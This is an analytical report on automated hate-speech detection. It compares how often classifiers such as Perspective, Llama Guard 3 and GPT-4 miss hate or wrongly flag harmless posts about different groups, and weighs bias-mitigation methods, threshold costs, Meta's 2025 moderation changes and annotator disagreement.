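The studies agree most about hate based on religion, which models tend to miss less often. It was under-represented among the misses in *HateDay*, Llama Guard 3 had its lowest FNR for religion in *PersonaHate*, and Perspective had its highest F1 for Christians in *HATEBENCH*. The last two results may not be independent, because both studies used 7,838 texts, probably the same ones. The pattern also doesn't hold for every model or religion, since Qwen3-4B caught only 24% of the hate against Muslims.

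The results for women conflict. *Lost in Moderation* rates them as the best-served group, and *Watching the Watchers* concludes that bias against them has mostly been corrected. But the eight open models did worst for women, and three of the four language models that Wang and Song tested missed more hate against women even when the wording was identical. The type of system may explain the difference, since the two audits examined dedicated moderation services, while the unfavourable results come from general language models prompted to detect hate. Perspective, a dedicated service, was also about as accurate for women as for other groups on *HateCheck*. Fasching and Lelkes ran both types of system on the same sentences, but their average scores and decision boundaries don't show how much hate each type missed.

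Hate against LGBTQ+ people appears to be among the best detected in some studies and among the worst in others. The results probably differ partly because of how the hate is expressed. Fasching and Lelkes used blunt sentences, and hate about sexual orientation received the highest scores. The five commercial services also did well on HateXplain's explicit posts but much worse on ToxiGen's implicit ones. In *HATEBENCH*, the low score for gay people may reflect wrongful flags more than missed hate. *PersonaHate* offers the clearest evidence of missed hate because it separates missed hate from wrongful flags. It found that Llama Guard 3 missed 27% of the hate about sexuality, more than in any other category.

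The eight open models' AUC was second lowest for Black people, but attacks based on race were under-represented among the misses in 8 of *HateDay*'s 12 samples. The commercial services tended to flag too many harmless texts about Black people, which lowers an AUC without any increase in missed hate. Such false positives could also explain the open models' low AUC.

The evidence on disabled, Asian and Latinx people comes mainly from the two audits of commercial services, which share most of their researchers and several datasets. For Asian and Latinx people, the evidence is supported by a plausible mechanism, as their group names often lowered the services' scores. For disabled people, the test of swapped terms was inconclusive because it included only 31 sentences about them. *Navigating the digital spectrum* did not include disabled people among its ten groups, and *HateDay* found so little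 hate against them that it counted it under "other".

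## Does reducing wrongful flags let more hate through?

With a fixed set of scores, a site can reduce wrongful flags only by raising its threshold, which usually lets more hate through. Recalibrating the Polish *Bielik Guard* classifiers reduced wrongful flags but let more hate through.

A better model can lower both the false positive rate and the false negative rate. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested classifiers on hateful statements and on replies that oppose them. The replies are hard to classify because many repeat the hateful claim, as in "The charge that Jews are born greedy arises from medieval stereotypes".

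| Model | FPR on counterspeech | FNR on hateful statements |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective, insult score | 4.4% | 61.1% |
| Perspective, toxicity score | 20.0% | 36.7% |
| Perspective, identity attack score | 21.1% | 33.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11.1% | 22.2% |
| GPT-4 | 8.9% | 20.0% |

Perspective's three scores trade one error for the other, while GPT-4 has lower rates of both than Perspective's identity attack score. (The margins of error are between 4 and 10 percentage points, so the difference between the two GPT models could be chance.)

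### What unequal toxic shares force

Some differences between groups are a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a test has N texts about a group, and a share p of them is toxic. The classifier catches N × p × (1 − FNR) toxic texts. If its precision is PPV (short for "positive predictive value"), each text it correctly flags comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV wrongful flags on average. Dividing the wrongful flags by the N × (1 − p) harmless texts gives

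FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) used this formula to study software that predicts which defendants will reoffend. It applies equally to toxicity. In the forum comments that Borkan and colleagues published, 28.4% of those mentioning gay or lesbian people are toxic, compared with 8% of all comments. With a precision of 80% and an FNR of 20% for both, 1,000 comments of each kind produce:

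| | Comments mentioning gay or lesbian people | All comments |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 284 | 80 |
| Harmless | 716 | 920 |
| Toxic and flagged | 227 | 64 |
| Harmless but flagged | 57 | 16 |
| FPR | 7.9% | 1.7% |

If precision and FNR are the same for both groups, the FPR for comments mentioning gay or lesbian people must therefore be more than four times as high. Requiring an FPR of 1.7% and a precision of 80% for both groups would raise the FNR for these comments from 20% to 82%.

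Equal precision isn't a requirement, though. If the classifier had an FPR of 1.7% and an FNR of 20% both for comments mentioning gay or lesbian people and for all comments, its precision would be 95% for the former and 80% for the latter. That would satisfy equalised odds and let no extra hate through, but the classifier must separate toxic from harmless comments about gay people well enough to reach those error rates.

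A similar conflict affects scores. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) describes a proof by Kleinberg and colleagues that no method can meet three conditions at once "except in highly constrained special cases". The first is calibration within groups, which means that among texts scored 0.7, for example, 70% are toxic whichever group they mention. The second is that toxic texts have the same average score in every group, and the third is the same requirement for harmless texts.

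*Resolving the Disparate Impact of Uncertainty* (Reich, 2021) shows that, because of uncertainty, classifiers often have both lower recall and a lower FPR for groups with a lower share of positive cases. This can happen even if the model ignores group membership. A toxicity classifier would therefore miss more of the abuse against groups that people seldom attack, and wrongly flag more of the harmless texts about groups that people often attack.

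### Reweighting the training data

Mokshit Surana measured both sides of the trade-off in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*. He trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on 160,000 of the forum comments and tested it on 20,000 others, about 91% of which mentioned no identity.

Ordinary training minimises the average error, so common kinds of comment dominate. Surana's first alternative, reweighting, gives each comment the weight

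w = N / (G × n)

where N is the number of comments, G the number of groups and n the number of comments in the comment's own group. A group here is a combination of identity and label, such as harmless comments that mention Muslims. Surana capped the weights at 50. His second alternative, Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), adjusts the weights during training to put more emphasis on groups where the model is doing badly.

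| Identity mentioned | BPSN, ordinary | BPSN, reweighted | BPSN, Group DRO | BNSP, ordinary | BNSP, reweighted | BNSP, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.780 | 0.884 | 0.866 | 0.948 | 0.830 | 0.855 |
| Male | 0.865 | 0.925 | 0.885 | 0.964 | 0.857 | 0.914 |
| Christian | 0.912 | 0.972 | 0.938 | 0.951 | 0.831 | 0.903 |
| Female | 0.880 | 0.940 | 0.892 | 0.954 | 0.852 | 0.926 |
| Black | 0.764 | 0.822 | 0.839 | – | – | – |
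| Muslim | 0.823 | 0.910 | 0.894 | – | – | – |
| Jewish | 0.850 | 0.928 | 0.883 | – | – | – |
| Gay or lesbian | 0.801 | 0.917 | 0.896 | – | – | – |

Both methods raised BPSN AUC for all eight identities and lowered BNSP AUC for all four where Surana could compute it. All of these changes were statistically significant. For these four identities, both methods lowered BNSP more than they raised BPSN. For comments mentioning women, for example, reweighting raised BPSN by 0.060 and lowered BNSP by 0.102.

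Subgroup AUC hardly changed, which helps to explain the result. The models ranked comments about a group lower for toxicity relative to background comments, but became no better at telling toxic from harmless comments about the group. More harmless comments about the group therefore ranked below toxic background comments, which raised BPSN, and more toxic ones ranked below harmless background comments, which lowered BNSP.

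Surana's table omits BNSP for Black, Muslim, Jewish and gay or lesbian people because the test set had fewer than 50 toxic comments about each group. This is a serious limitation because people often attack these groups online, and the experiment doesn't show whether the gains in BPSN came with more missed toxic comments about them.

Surana does not report the FPR or FNR at any threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, Surana reports only how far each group's overall error rate exceeds the background's. Reweighting narrowed this gap for comments mentioning Muslims, Christians and gay or lesbian people, but widened it for those mentioning white people, Black people, women and men. For comments mentioning Black people, the gap grew from 16.7 to 22.8 percentage points, even though BPSN had improved.

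### Better ranking, worse calibration

Reweighting also made the scores harder to interpret. Surana measured calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE), which is ideally zero. ECE sorts predictions into 15 bands by score and averages the difference between the accuracy the scores imply and the actual accuracy.

| | Ordinary | Reweighted | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background ECE | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.118 |
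| Excess for white people | 0.077 | 0.232 | 0.017 |
| Excess for Black people | 0.085 | 0.230 | 0.027 |
| Excess for Jewish people | 0.134 | 0.160 | 0.011 |
| Excess for gay or lesbian people | 0.087 | 0.153 | −0.004 |
| Excess for women | 0.029 | 0.069 | 0.007 |

The ordinary model was well calibrated on the background but less well calibrated for every identity, and reweighting increased the difference for all eight. Group DRO removed the difference only by making its scores unreliable for every kind of comment. ECE tends to be too high in small samples, so the sample of 83 comments may account for part of the higher ECE for Jewish people. Sample size doesn't explain why reweighting raised ECE on the same comments.

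The change matters most to sites that delete only comments with very high scores. The ordinary model scored none of the harmless comments about gay or lesbian people above 0.9. The reweighted model scored 6.4% of them that high, although the average score for these comments fell from 0.167 to 0.076. The percentages fit a total of 94 harmless comments, so 6.4% is only six comments. But the share above 0.9 also rose for harmless comments mentioning white people, from 0.5% to 10.4%. A site with a threshold of 0.9 could therefore wrongly flag more comments after a change that raised BPSN AUC.

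Surana also tried to repair the ordinary model after training. Choosing a separate threshold for each identity barely changed the error gap for white people (from 19.9 to 19.7 points) and increased it for Muslims (from 9.3 to 11.2). Leaving the least certain 30% of comments undecided, for example for a human moderator, reduced the overall error rate on the rest from 5.35% to 0.75%. Human review of uncertain cases can thus reduce both kinds of error at once, but it helped much less with comments mentioning white people, whose error rate was still 11.4 points above the background's. The model made many of these errors with high confidence, so they would not have reached a moderator.

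Surana nonetheless considers reweighting the more defensible choice in practice. That is hard to reconcile with the BNSP losses unless wrongful flags matter more than missed toxicity.

Weighting can also reduce the number of toxic comments a classifier misses. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark that includes the same forum comments, found that a classifier with ordinary training correctly classified only 57.4% of toxic comments mentioning less common religions, an FNR of 42.6%. Giving toxic and harmless comments equal weight raised the lowest accuracy for any group to 69.2%. With Group DRO applied to the two labels, accuracy on harmless comments was lowest for those mentioning Black people. Giving these comments their own weight helped slightly, but accuracy fell for some others, including harmless comments mentioning LGBTQ people.

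### Adding harmless examples

Adding harmless training examples has appeared to reduce wrongful flags while letting less hate through than reweighting does. In Dixon and colleagues' experiment, it narrowed the gaps in both false positive and false negative rates. It also raised Perspective's BPSN AUC for "gay" on the templates without lowering BNSP AUC.

But the blatant templates are a poor test of whether a model has started to miss hate it used to catch. On the harder *HateCheck* sentences, Perspective's FPR fell between the first test and 2025, while its FNR rose. A trade-off would produce this pattern, but other changes to the model could also explain it.

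In Twitter's experiment on real tweets, the differences between keywords in BPSN and BNSP AUC both narrowed slightly, and Yee and colleagues measured only a small loss in overall performance. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is sensitive to errors on rare abusive tweets, fell from 0.657 to 0.645, a drop smaller than its standard deviation of 0.017. However, a narrower range between the best and worst keywords doesn't show that the model misses less abuse, because the range would also narrow if BNSP AUC fell for the best keyword and stayed the same for the worst.

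### Training on edited texts

Efforts to catch more hate can increase wrongful flags. *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias* compared models trained on original texts with models trained partly on edited versions, in which a person had changed as few words as possible to reverse the label, for example by turning a sexist tweet into a non-sexist one. It tested both kinds of model on tweets containing identity or gender words and on *HateCheck*, using only the sentences about women for the sexism models.

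| Task and model | Test | FPR, original → with edits | FNR, original → with edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, BERT | Tweets | 36% → 43% | 44% → 24% |
| Hate speech, logistic regression | Tweets | 12% → 31% | 93% → 53% |
| Sexism, BERT | Tweets | 16% → 37% | 64% → 33% |
| Sexism, logistic regression | Tweets | 19% → 29% | 71% → 56% |
| Hate speech, BERT | *HateCheck* | 24% → 8% | 35% → 13% |
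| Hate speech, logistic regression | *HateCheck* | 45% → 50% | 47% → 28% |
| Sexism, BERT | *HateCheck* | 32% → 49% | 57% → 41% |
| Sexism, logistic regression | *HateCheck* | 32% → 60% | 65% → 32% |

The FNR fell in all eight comparisons, and the FPR rose in seven. The paper concentrates on the increase in wrongful flags, but in six of those seven cases the FNR fell by more percentage points than the FPR rose. An auditor who looked only at false positives would reject a method that cut the FNR from 44% to 24% for BERT and hateful tweets while raising the FPR by seven points.

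The exception was BERT trained to detect hate speech and tested on *HateCheck*, where both rates fell by more than half. The sentences that only the model trained on original texts got wrong included positive statements such as "I absolutely adore Muslims". The researchers point out that 55% of the edits for hate speech changed words expressing emotion. A model trained on the same group with "hate" in one text and "adore" in another can learn that the group's name doesn't determine whether a text is hateful. The FPR was generally highest when the edits changed the identity words themselves, probably because the model learned to rely on those words more.

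### Making the model read the whole sentence

Another approach stops a model from relying too heavily on a single word. *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists* adds a term to BERT's training that favours spreading attention over the whole sentence. The method needs no list of identity words. On English templates about women, average BPSN and BNSP AUC both rose from 0.666 to 0.752.

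The two averages are equal because, across all the terms, both metrics compare the same pairs of sentences. Suppose the test has only two terms, "gay" and "straight", used in the same sentences. BPSN for "gay" compares harmless sentences about gay people with toxic ones about straight people, and BNSP for "straight" makes exactly the same comparison. With more terms, the two averages still cover the same pairs. They therefore can't show whether the method reduced one kind of error by increasing the other.

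The published F1 scores can. Half of the templates are hateful, so the F1 for hateful sentences and the average F1 for both classes together determine the FPR and FNR. The conversion gives these rates, though only roughly if the F1 scores are averages over several training runs:

| Templates | FPR, BERT → with regularisation | FNR, BERT → with regularisation |
|---|---|---|
| Misogyny, English | 56% → 57% | 25% → 14% |
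| Misogyny, Italian | 88% → 88% | 17% → 14% |
| Hate speech, English | 26% → 93% | 69% → 2% |

The paper opens with an example of a wrongful flag, but the FPR didn't fall on any of its template sets. On the misogyny templates, the model missed less with almost the same FPR, which is a real improvement. On the hate speech templates, the model flagged nearly everything. That model's training data was 88% hateful, so its strong tendency to flag isn't surprising. BPSN and BNSP AUC, which don't depend on the threshold, still rose by about 0.04.

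### Smaller gaps are not fewer errors

Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, compared six ways of reducing bias in BERT on the forum comments. They report gaps between groups rather than the error rates themselves. For race (Black and white) and gender, the gap is simply the difference between the two groups' rates. For religion, it is the sum of three groups' distances from their average. Each cell gives the FPR gap followed by the FNR gap, in percentage points:

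| Training | Race | Gender | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.5 / 10.0 | 0.0 / 12.0 | 5.8 / 30.9 |
| Balanced by group and label | 2.4 / 10.6 | 1.0 / 7.3 | 3.1 / 33.1 |
| Identity words swapped | 5.9 / 18.5 | 2.0 / 7.6 | 5.7 / 24.1 |
| Attention regularisation | 1.0 / 11.7 | 0.1 / 7.1 | 5.0 / 26.5 |

In the ordinary model, the groups differed far more in missed toxicity (FNR) than in wrongful flags (FPR). None of the six methods narrowed both gaps for race. For gender, all six narrowed the FNR gap and widened the FPR gap, which had been almost zero. Because these results only compare groups, they don't show whether the models missed more toxicity in total.

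Swapping identity words, which means adding copies of comments with another group's name, made the model less sensitive to the name but widened both gaps for race. Changing the race mentioned in a comment moved the predicted probability by 0.5 points on average, down from 3.2 points. Comments about Black and white people differ in more than the name, so a model can score the names alike and still make unequal errors, as Reich's result would suggest.

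Wang and colleagues had more success by penalizing the model for relying on identity words. They used methods that estimate how much each word contributes to a prediction, and trained the model to keep the contribution of identity words small. This consistently reduced the FNR gap for race, gender and religion, with little or no loss of accuracy. But they selected the best model separately for each measure, so the model with the smallest FNR gap may not have the smallest FPR gap.

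An instruction may be enough to narrow a prompted model's false positive rate (FPR) gap. Telling Qwen3-4B not to rely on stereotypes about religion reduced the FPR gap from 21.1 to 4.7 points and raised accuracy from 77.5% to 80.5%, while the false negative rate (FNR) gap stayed at about 5 points. For gender, the same kind of instruction narrowed the FPR gap from 1.4 to 0.4 points but widened the FNR gap from 3.7 to 5.2.

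### Teaching a distinction

The best trade-off between wrongful flags and missed hate comes from a method aimed specifically at the mistake of treating mentions of hateful words as uses of them. Gligorić and colleagues explained the difference to GPT-4, gave it examples, and asked it to reason step by step.

| Prompt | FPR on counterspeech | FNR on hateful statements |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.9% | 20.0% |
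| With an explanation | 5.4% | 20.2% |
| With examples | 5.0% | 20.2% |
| With explanation, examples and reasoning | 1.6% | 22.4% |

The full prompt removed more than four fifths of the wrongful flags, while the false negative rate rose by 2.4 points, well within the margin of error. Evidence also suggests that the real difficulty was distinguishing use from mention. Across counterspeech against hate and misinformation, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 15.8% of the replies it had failed to recognise as mentions, but 4.5% of those it had recognised.

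The FNR might rise further on a real platform, because all the hateful statements in this test used the hateful words directly. Gligorić and colleagues warn that people can disguise harmful content as counterspeech, and a model with this prompt might let it through.

### When the trade-off appears

Lowering a model's scores for all texts about a group, both hateful and harmless, works like raising the threshold for that group. Wrongful flags fall, but misses rise unless the hateful texts scored high enough to stay above the threshold. Reweighting seems to have worked largely this way, at least in the middle of the score range. Edited texts and the instructions about quotation could do better because they gave the model information about how hateful texts differ from harmless ones that look similar.

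Developers can use Subgroup AUC as an early warning that a model may be letting more hate through. If BPSN AUC rises but Subgroup AUC does not, the model has probably just moved the group's texts down the ranking, and developers should look for hate that it newly misses. For this check, they need a test set with enough hate that isn't blatant. They also need the FPR and FNR at the site's own threshold, since all the AUCs can improve while the model starts flagging almost everything.

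Better training cannot remove the trade-off when the text alone doesn't show whether a post is hateful. Twitter's model processed each tweet without information about its author or the conversation around it. As Yee and colleagues point out, some people accept a reclaimed slur only from members of the group it targets. If a member of the group and someone attacking it post the same words, a model given only those words has to flag both tweets or neither.

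## Which error costs more, and who decides what counts as hate?

When a site can't avoid both kinds of error, it has to choose which one to risk. The right choice depends on how much worse one error is than the other, which error rates don't measure.

### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that a post is hateful, c_FP the cost of a wrongful flag and c_FN the cost of a miss, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging the post has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_FP, and letting it pass has an expected cost of p × c_FN. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

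p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

If missing a hateful post is three times as bad as wrongly flagging a harmless one, a site should flag any post with more than a 25% chance of being hateful, including one with a 40% chance. The cutoff rises to 75% if a wrongful flag is three times as bad as a miss, and the site should then let the 40% post pass.

The same reasoning applies to a whole site. In the invented example of 1,000 comments from the first section, the classifier made 46 wrongful flags and 20 misses at one threshold, and 138 wrongful flags and 8 misses at a lower one. With the cost of a wrongful flag set at 1, the total costs are:

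| Cost of a miss | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 46 + 60 = 106 | 138 + 24 = 162 |
| 10 | 46 + 200 = 246 | 138 + 80 = 218 |

The lower threshold prevents 12 misses but adds 92 wrongful flags, so it is worth using only if a miss is at least 7.7 times as bad as a wrongful flag.

The rule works only if the classifier's scores are real probabilities, and many are not. Suppose 40% of the posts about women that score 0.2 are hateful. A site with a cutoff of 0.25 would flag none of them, even though their true probability of being hateful, 0.4, is above the cutoff. The harm from an error also varies from post to post. Deleting a harmless post does more harm than ranking it lower, and missing a death threat does more harm than missing a sneer.

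### How users rate the two errors

In *How do you feel?* (2023), Lammerts, Lippmann and colleagues asked social media users how much they agreed with the decisions of a fictional platform. Each of the five outcomes below had eight example tweets. Half of the 136 participants in the main study could answer with any number they liked, which the researchers then rescaled, and the other half used a 100-level scale. Negative values mean disagreement.

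| Decision | Free scale | 100-level scale |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless post left alone | 36.3 | 86.3 |
| Hateful post detected | 18.2 | 77.0 |
| Post sent to a human moderator | −4.8 | −16.4 |
| Harmless post flagged | −16.7 | −51.0 |
| Hateful post missed | −28.1 | −62.4 |

Participants rated missed hate as 1.7 times as bad as a wrongful flag on the free scale and 1.2 times as bad on the other scale. The paper's own table contradicts its discussion, which concludes that users would rather put up with hate speech than see an innocent person punished.

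Weighting the two errors by these ratings gives a cutoff of 0.37 on the free scale and 0.45 on the other. But participants also valued correct decisions, above all the decision to leave a harmless post alone. If a wrongful flag also counts as losing the 36.3 points the site would have earned by leaving the post alone, its weight rises to 53.0. The weight of a miss rises to 46.2 in the same way, and the cutoff becomes 0.53. The survey can therefore support a cutoff above or below one half, depending on whether correct decisions count.

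Human review caused a small amount of harm because the post stayed visible for up to 24 hours. If only the negative ratings count and the moderator always decides correctly, review causes the least expected harm for any post with a probability of hate between about 17% and 71%.

These numbers are rough because the missed posts and the wrongly flagged posts were different tweets, so the ratings partly reflect how bad the examples were. One missed tweet was about wanting to rape a woman, while one wrongly flagged tweet complained about a meeting on immigration. The platform only ranked flagged posts lower, and people might object more strongly to deletion. Participants also answered as readers of the feed, not as people whose posts had been flagged or who were the targets of missed ones.

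A larger survey tested whether people care who the target is. Theocharis, Kosmidis and colleagues (2026), in *Ideology and free speech values predict content moderation preferences*, showed 13,475 people in ten countries a post calling for the punishment of "those filthy animals". The text stayed the same, but the survey described the target as differing from the attacker in ethnicity or skin colour, in gender or in sexual orientation. Participants chose between leaving the post up, adding a warning label, showing it to fewer people, removing it and suspending the account.

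Most people wanted the platform to do something, and the target made little difference. Support was lowest in the United States and much higher in France, Brazil and South Africa. In every country, people who put preventing harm ahead of free speech were more likely to favour removal or suspension. The post was deliberately extreme, so the survey doesn't show how many wrongful removals people would accept to catch less obvious hate. But it doesn't support using a classifier that misses more hate when the target is a woman.

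### What platforms have chosen

In January 2025 Joel Kaplan, chief global affairs officer of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, wrote, "We have been over-enforcing our rules, limiting legitimate political debate", in a post quoted in *Meta Changed Its Speech Rules. Then Threats Against Politicians Skyrocketed*. Meta scaled back automated enforcement, relied more on reports from users and raised the cutoff in the cost rule by requiring more confidence before its systems removed a post. It also changed the label by relaxing its rules on what people may say, so some posts that used to count as hate no longer do.

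The free-expression case for a high cutoff is strong partly because hate is rare. At the average rate in *HateDay*, 100,000 tweets contain 700 hateful ones. A classifier with an FPR of 1% and an FNR of 30% would catch 490 of them and wrongly flag 993 harmless tweets. Deleting every flagged tweet would do more good than harm only if a miss is more than twice as bad as a wrongful flag. Participants in Lammerts and colleagues' survey did not think a miss was that much worse.

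Those who prioritize the targets of hate speech can reply that counting posts understates the harm, because a single missed post may reach thousands of readers. *HateDay* cites a survey in which two thirds of social media users said they often encounter hate speech, possibly because recommendation algorithms spread it. Theocharis and colleagues argue that hate and harassment can also keep people out of public debate, and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, makes the same point about threats against politicians.

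Both arguments are therefore partly about who gets to speak. Chen and Lee cite research in which posts about personal experiences of racism were flagged disproportionately often, and Black users who saw this happen felt a weaker sense of belonging.

### What happened after Meta's change

The Center for Countering Digital Hate compared nearly eight million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of Congress in the six months before and after Meta eased content moderation. Abusive comments rose from about 24,000 to 78,000 and violent threats from 1,800 to about 7,600, according to KSL's *Violent threats against lawmakers surged after Meta eased content moderation, report finds*. The Anti-Defamation League found that antisemitic harassment of Jewish members of Congress on Facebook rose almost fivefold, according to The Jerusalem Post. Meta denies that its changes fuelled a rise in antisemitic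 content, the same newspaper reports in *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content*.

We can't tell from these figures how much Meta's FNR rose, because they cover only the abuse that stayed up, and the FNR also depends on how much Meta removed. If people posted the same amount of abuse in both periods, at most 24,000 of every 78,000 abusive comments, or 31%, stayed up before the change. So weaker moderation alone could explain the increase only if Meta had previously been removing at least 69% of the abuse.

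That seems doubtful. Lammerts and colleagues cite a 2021 estimate that Facebook removed less than 5% of hateful content. If the share was close to that low for these comments, most of the increase came from people posting more abuse. They may have posted more because they expected no consequences, which would still be an effect of the policy, or because American politics became more heated after the change of president that same month. The counts also contain errors, since the Center identified the abuse with an AI classifier, according to Particle.news' *Meta Moderation Rollback Linked to Surge in Threats Against U.S. Lawmakers*.

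Platforms' own statistics seldom show how much hate speech they miss. Stanford HAI's *Why AI Struggles To Recognize Toxic Speech on Social Media* (2021) reports that Facebook said it removed 27 million pieces of hate speech in the last three months of 2020, and that its systems acted before any user complained in 97% of cases. The 97% is a share of the posts Facebook removed, not of all the hate speech on the site, so it could be accurate even if the systems missed 95% of hate speech (an FNR of 95%).

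Wrongful removals also continue. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta's systems delete Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake and that users often can appeal only to another AI. *Meta-Beschäftigte werfen der KI-Moderation falsche Löschungen vor* (Dobler, 2026) reports that in November 2026, Meta employees complained of wrongful deletions. Accounts can be banned for many reasons besides hate speech, so these reports provide little evidence about Meta's false positive rate for hate speech.

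### A miss depends on the label

A post is a false negative only if someone has labelled it hateful. Meta left up a fake video of a British local politician, which was correct by its own reading of the rules. In *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions, found hate speech against refugees in the video and ordered its removal. Under that ruling, Meta's decision to leave the video up was a false negative.

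The people a word targets may not agree on a label either. *Using LLMs to Moderate Content* (Boicel, 2024) gives the example of the Slants, an Asian American rock band that won a US Supreme Court case for the right to register its name, a slur, as a trademark. Many Asian American organisations still objected.

In *Whose Judgments Count?*, Chen and Lee (2026) studied how much it matters who labels comments. They used 501,540 ratings in which 16,221 Americans judged how toxic online comments were and whether a site should remove them. Given the same comments, women wanted removal slightly more often than men (33% compared with 30%). Asian, Black and Hispanic respondents wanted it more often than white respondents.

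Chen and Lee then simulated moderation by teams of 20 respondents. For each comment, one randomly chosen team member who had rated it decided whether it stayed. The researchers measured how much this reduced the toxicity that each group perceived in the remaining comments. As the share of men on the team rose from 10% to 90%, the reduction for women fell from 22.5% to 12%.

Making the team representative of the US population did not protect everyone equally. Black respondents had the smallest reduction of any racial group, between 10.6% and 13.5%, with all four realistic teams that Chen and Lee tried. Lesbian, gay and bisexual respondents did worse than others unless they made up more than about 40% of the team, or about 70% when a majority of five members decided.

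The simulation exposes a weakness in published false negative rates. If a mostly male group of annotators labels a comment harmless but most women would remove it, a classifier that lets it pass is marked correct. The simulation does not model any real platform, and its comments came from a collection that deliberately included many disputed ones. It also measures what each group finds toxic, not hate aimed at that group.

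Earlier work at Stanford measured how much ignoring such disagreement inflates classifiers' scores. The researchers estimated each annotator's settled opinion by checking how consistently the person labelled similar texts, which let them filter out slips and indecision. Stanford HAI reports that toxicity models that had scored an AUC of 0.95 scored at most 0.73 when judged against these opinions. The models are now old, but better ones can't remove the whole shortfall, because if seven people in ten consider a comment toxic, any single decision will contradict at least three of them.

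### Missed posts are often disputed posts

In *HateDay*, ambiguous tweets made up a larger share of the hateful tweets that classifiers missed than of all hateful tweets. Three annotators labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral, and a hateful tweet counted as ambiguous if one annotator disagreed with the other two.

The annotators had written guidelines and had practised until they agreed well. All three chose the same label for 93.4% of the tweets, but most tweets are plainly harmless. Two annotators outvoted a third on 6.4% of tweets, about nine times the share that was hateful. (Many of these disputes were presumably about whether a tweet was offensive or neutral.)

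Models miss ambiguous hate more often for two possible reasons. Some of these tweets may not be hateful, in which case the model's output agrees with the outvoted annotator's label. Others may be hateful in a way that is hard for both people and models to recognise, such as a coded reference that only one group understands. A better model should flag only the second kind.

Ambiguity can also create a gap between groups. Suppose a classifier misses 10% of the hate that all annotators recognise and 50% of the hate that divides them, whichever group it targets:

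| | Unanimous posts missed | Disputed posts missed | FNR, all hateful posts | FNR, unanimous posts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 6 of 60 | 20 of 40 | 26% | 10% |
| Group B | 9 of 90 | 5 of 10 | 14% | 10% |

The gap of 12 percentage points disappears when only unanimous labels count. But those labels leave out much of the hate that is hardest to detect, so the lack of a gap doesn't make them better. If researchers publish both rates, readers can see how much of a gap depends on disputed posts.

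### When every model is "wrong"

Sometimes the disagreement is between the models' answers and the benchmark's labels. Wang and Song found 26 *HateCheck* sentences that all four of their language models got wrong. Independent errors would have produced about 2.7 such sentences on average, even allowing for differences in difficulty between types of sentence.

In 24 of the 26, the sentence abuses an individual (such as "You are human garbage") or a target that *HateCheck* doesn't count as protected. The benchmark labels these sentences non-hateful, but all four models classified them as hate speech. These predictions are false positives on *HateCheck* but would be correct on a test of toxicity.

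Relabelling the 24 sentences as hateful would change the scores on *HateCheck* even though the classifiers would behave the same. Each model's FPR would fall by about two percentage points. Any classifier that had followed the benchmark's definition exactly would have 24 new false negatives, which would raise its FNR by almost one percentage point.

### Which gaps survive a change of label

The least reliable gaps are those for groups whose protected status is disputed, such as political groups in *HateDay* and immigrants in Wang and Song's test of Hy4 Preview. For example, Hy4 missed the sentence "Allowing any more immigrants into government will ruin our country," describing it as political commentary. *HateCheck* labels the sentence hateful, but some defenders of free expression would agree with Hy4, because immigration is a subject of ordinary political debate in a way that disability,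 for example, is not.

Gaps measured on real posts are somewhat more reliable if they persist among posts that all annotators consider hateful, and if annotators from the targeted group would choose the same labels. Few of the studies described earlier report either check.

The gap for women on identical sentences is the most secure finding because it doesn't depend on the benchmark's labels being right. Hy4 let 30 sentences about women pass but flagged the same sentences about other groups. If the sentences are hateful, the model missed hate against women; if they aren't, it wrongly flagged harmless sentences about the other groups. A new definition of hate could change which error the model made, but it could justify both decisions only if it protected those groups and not women.
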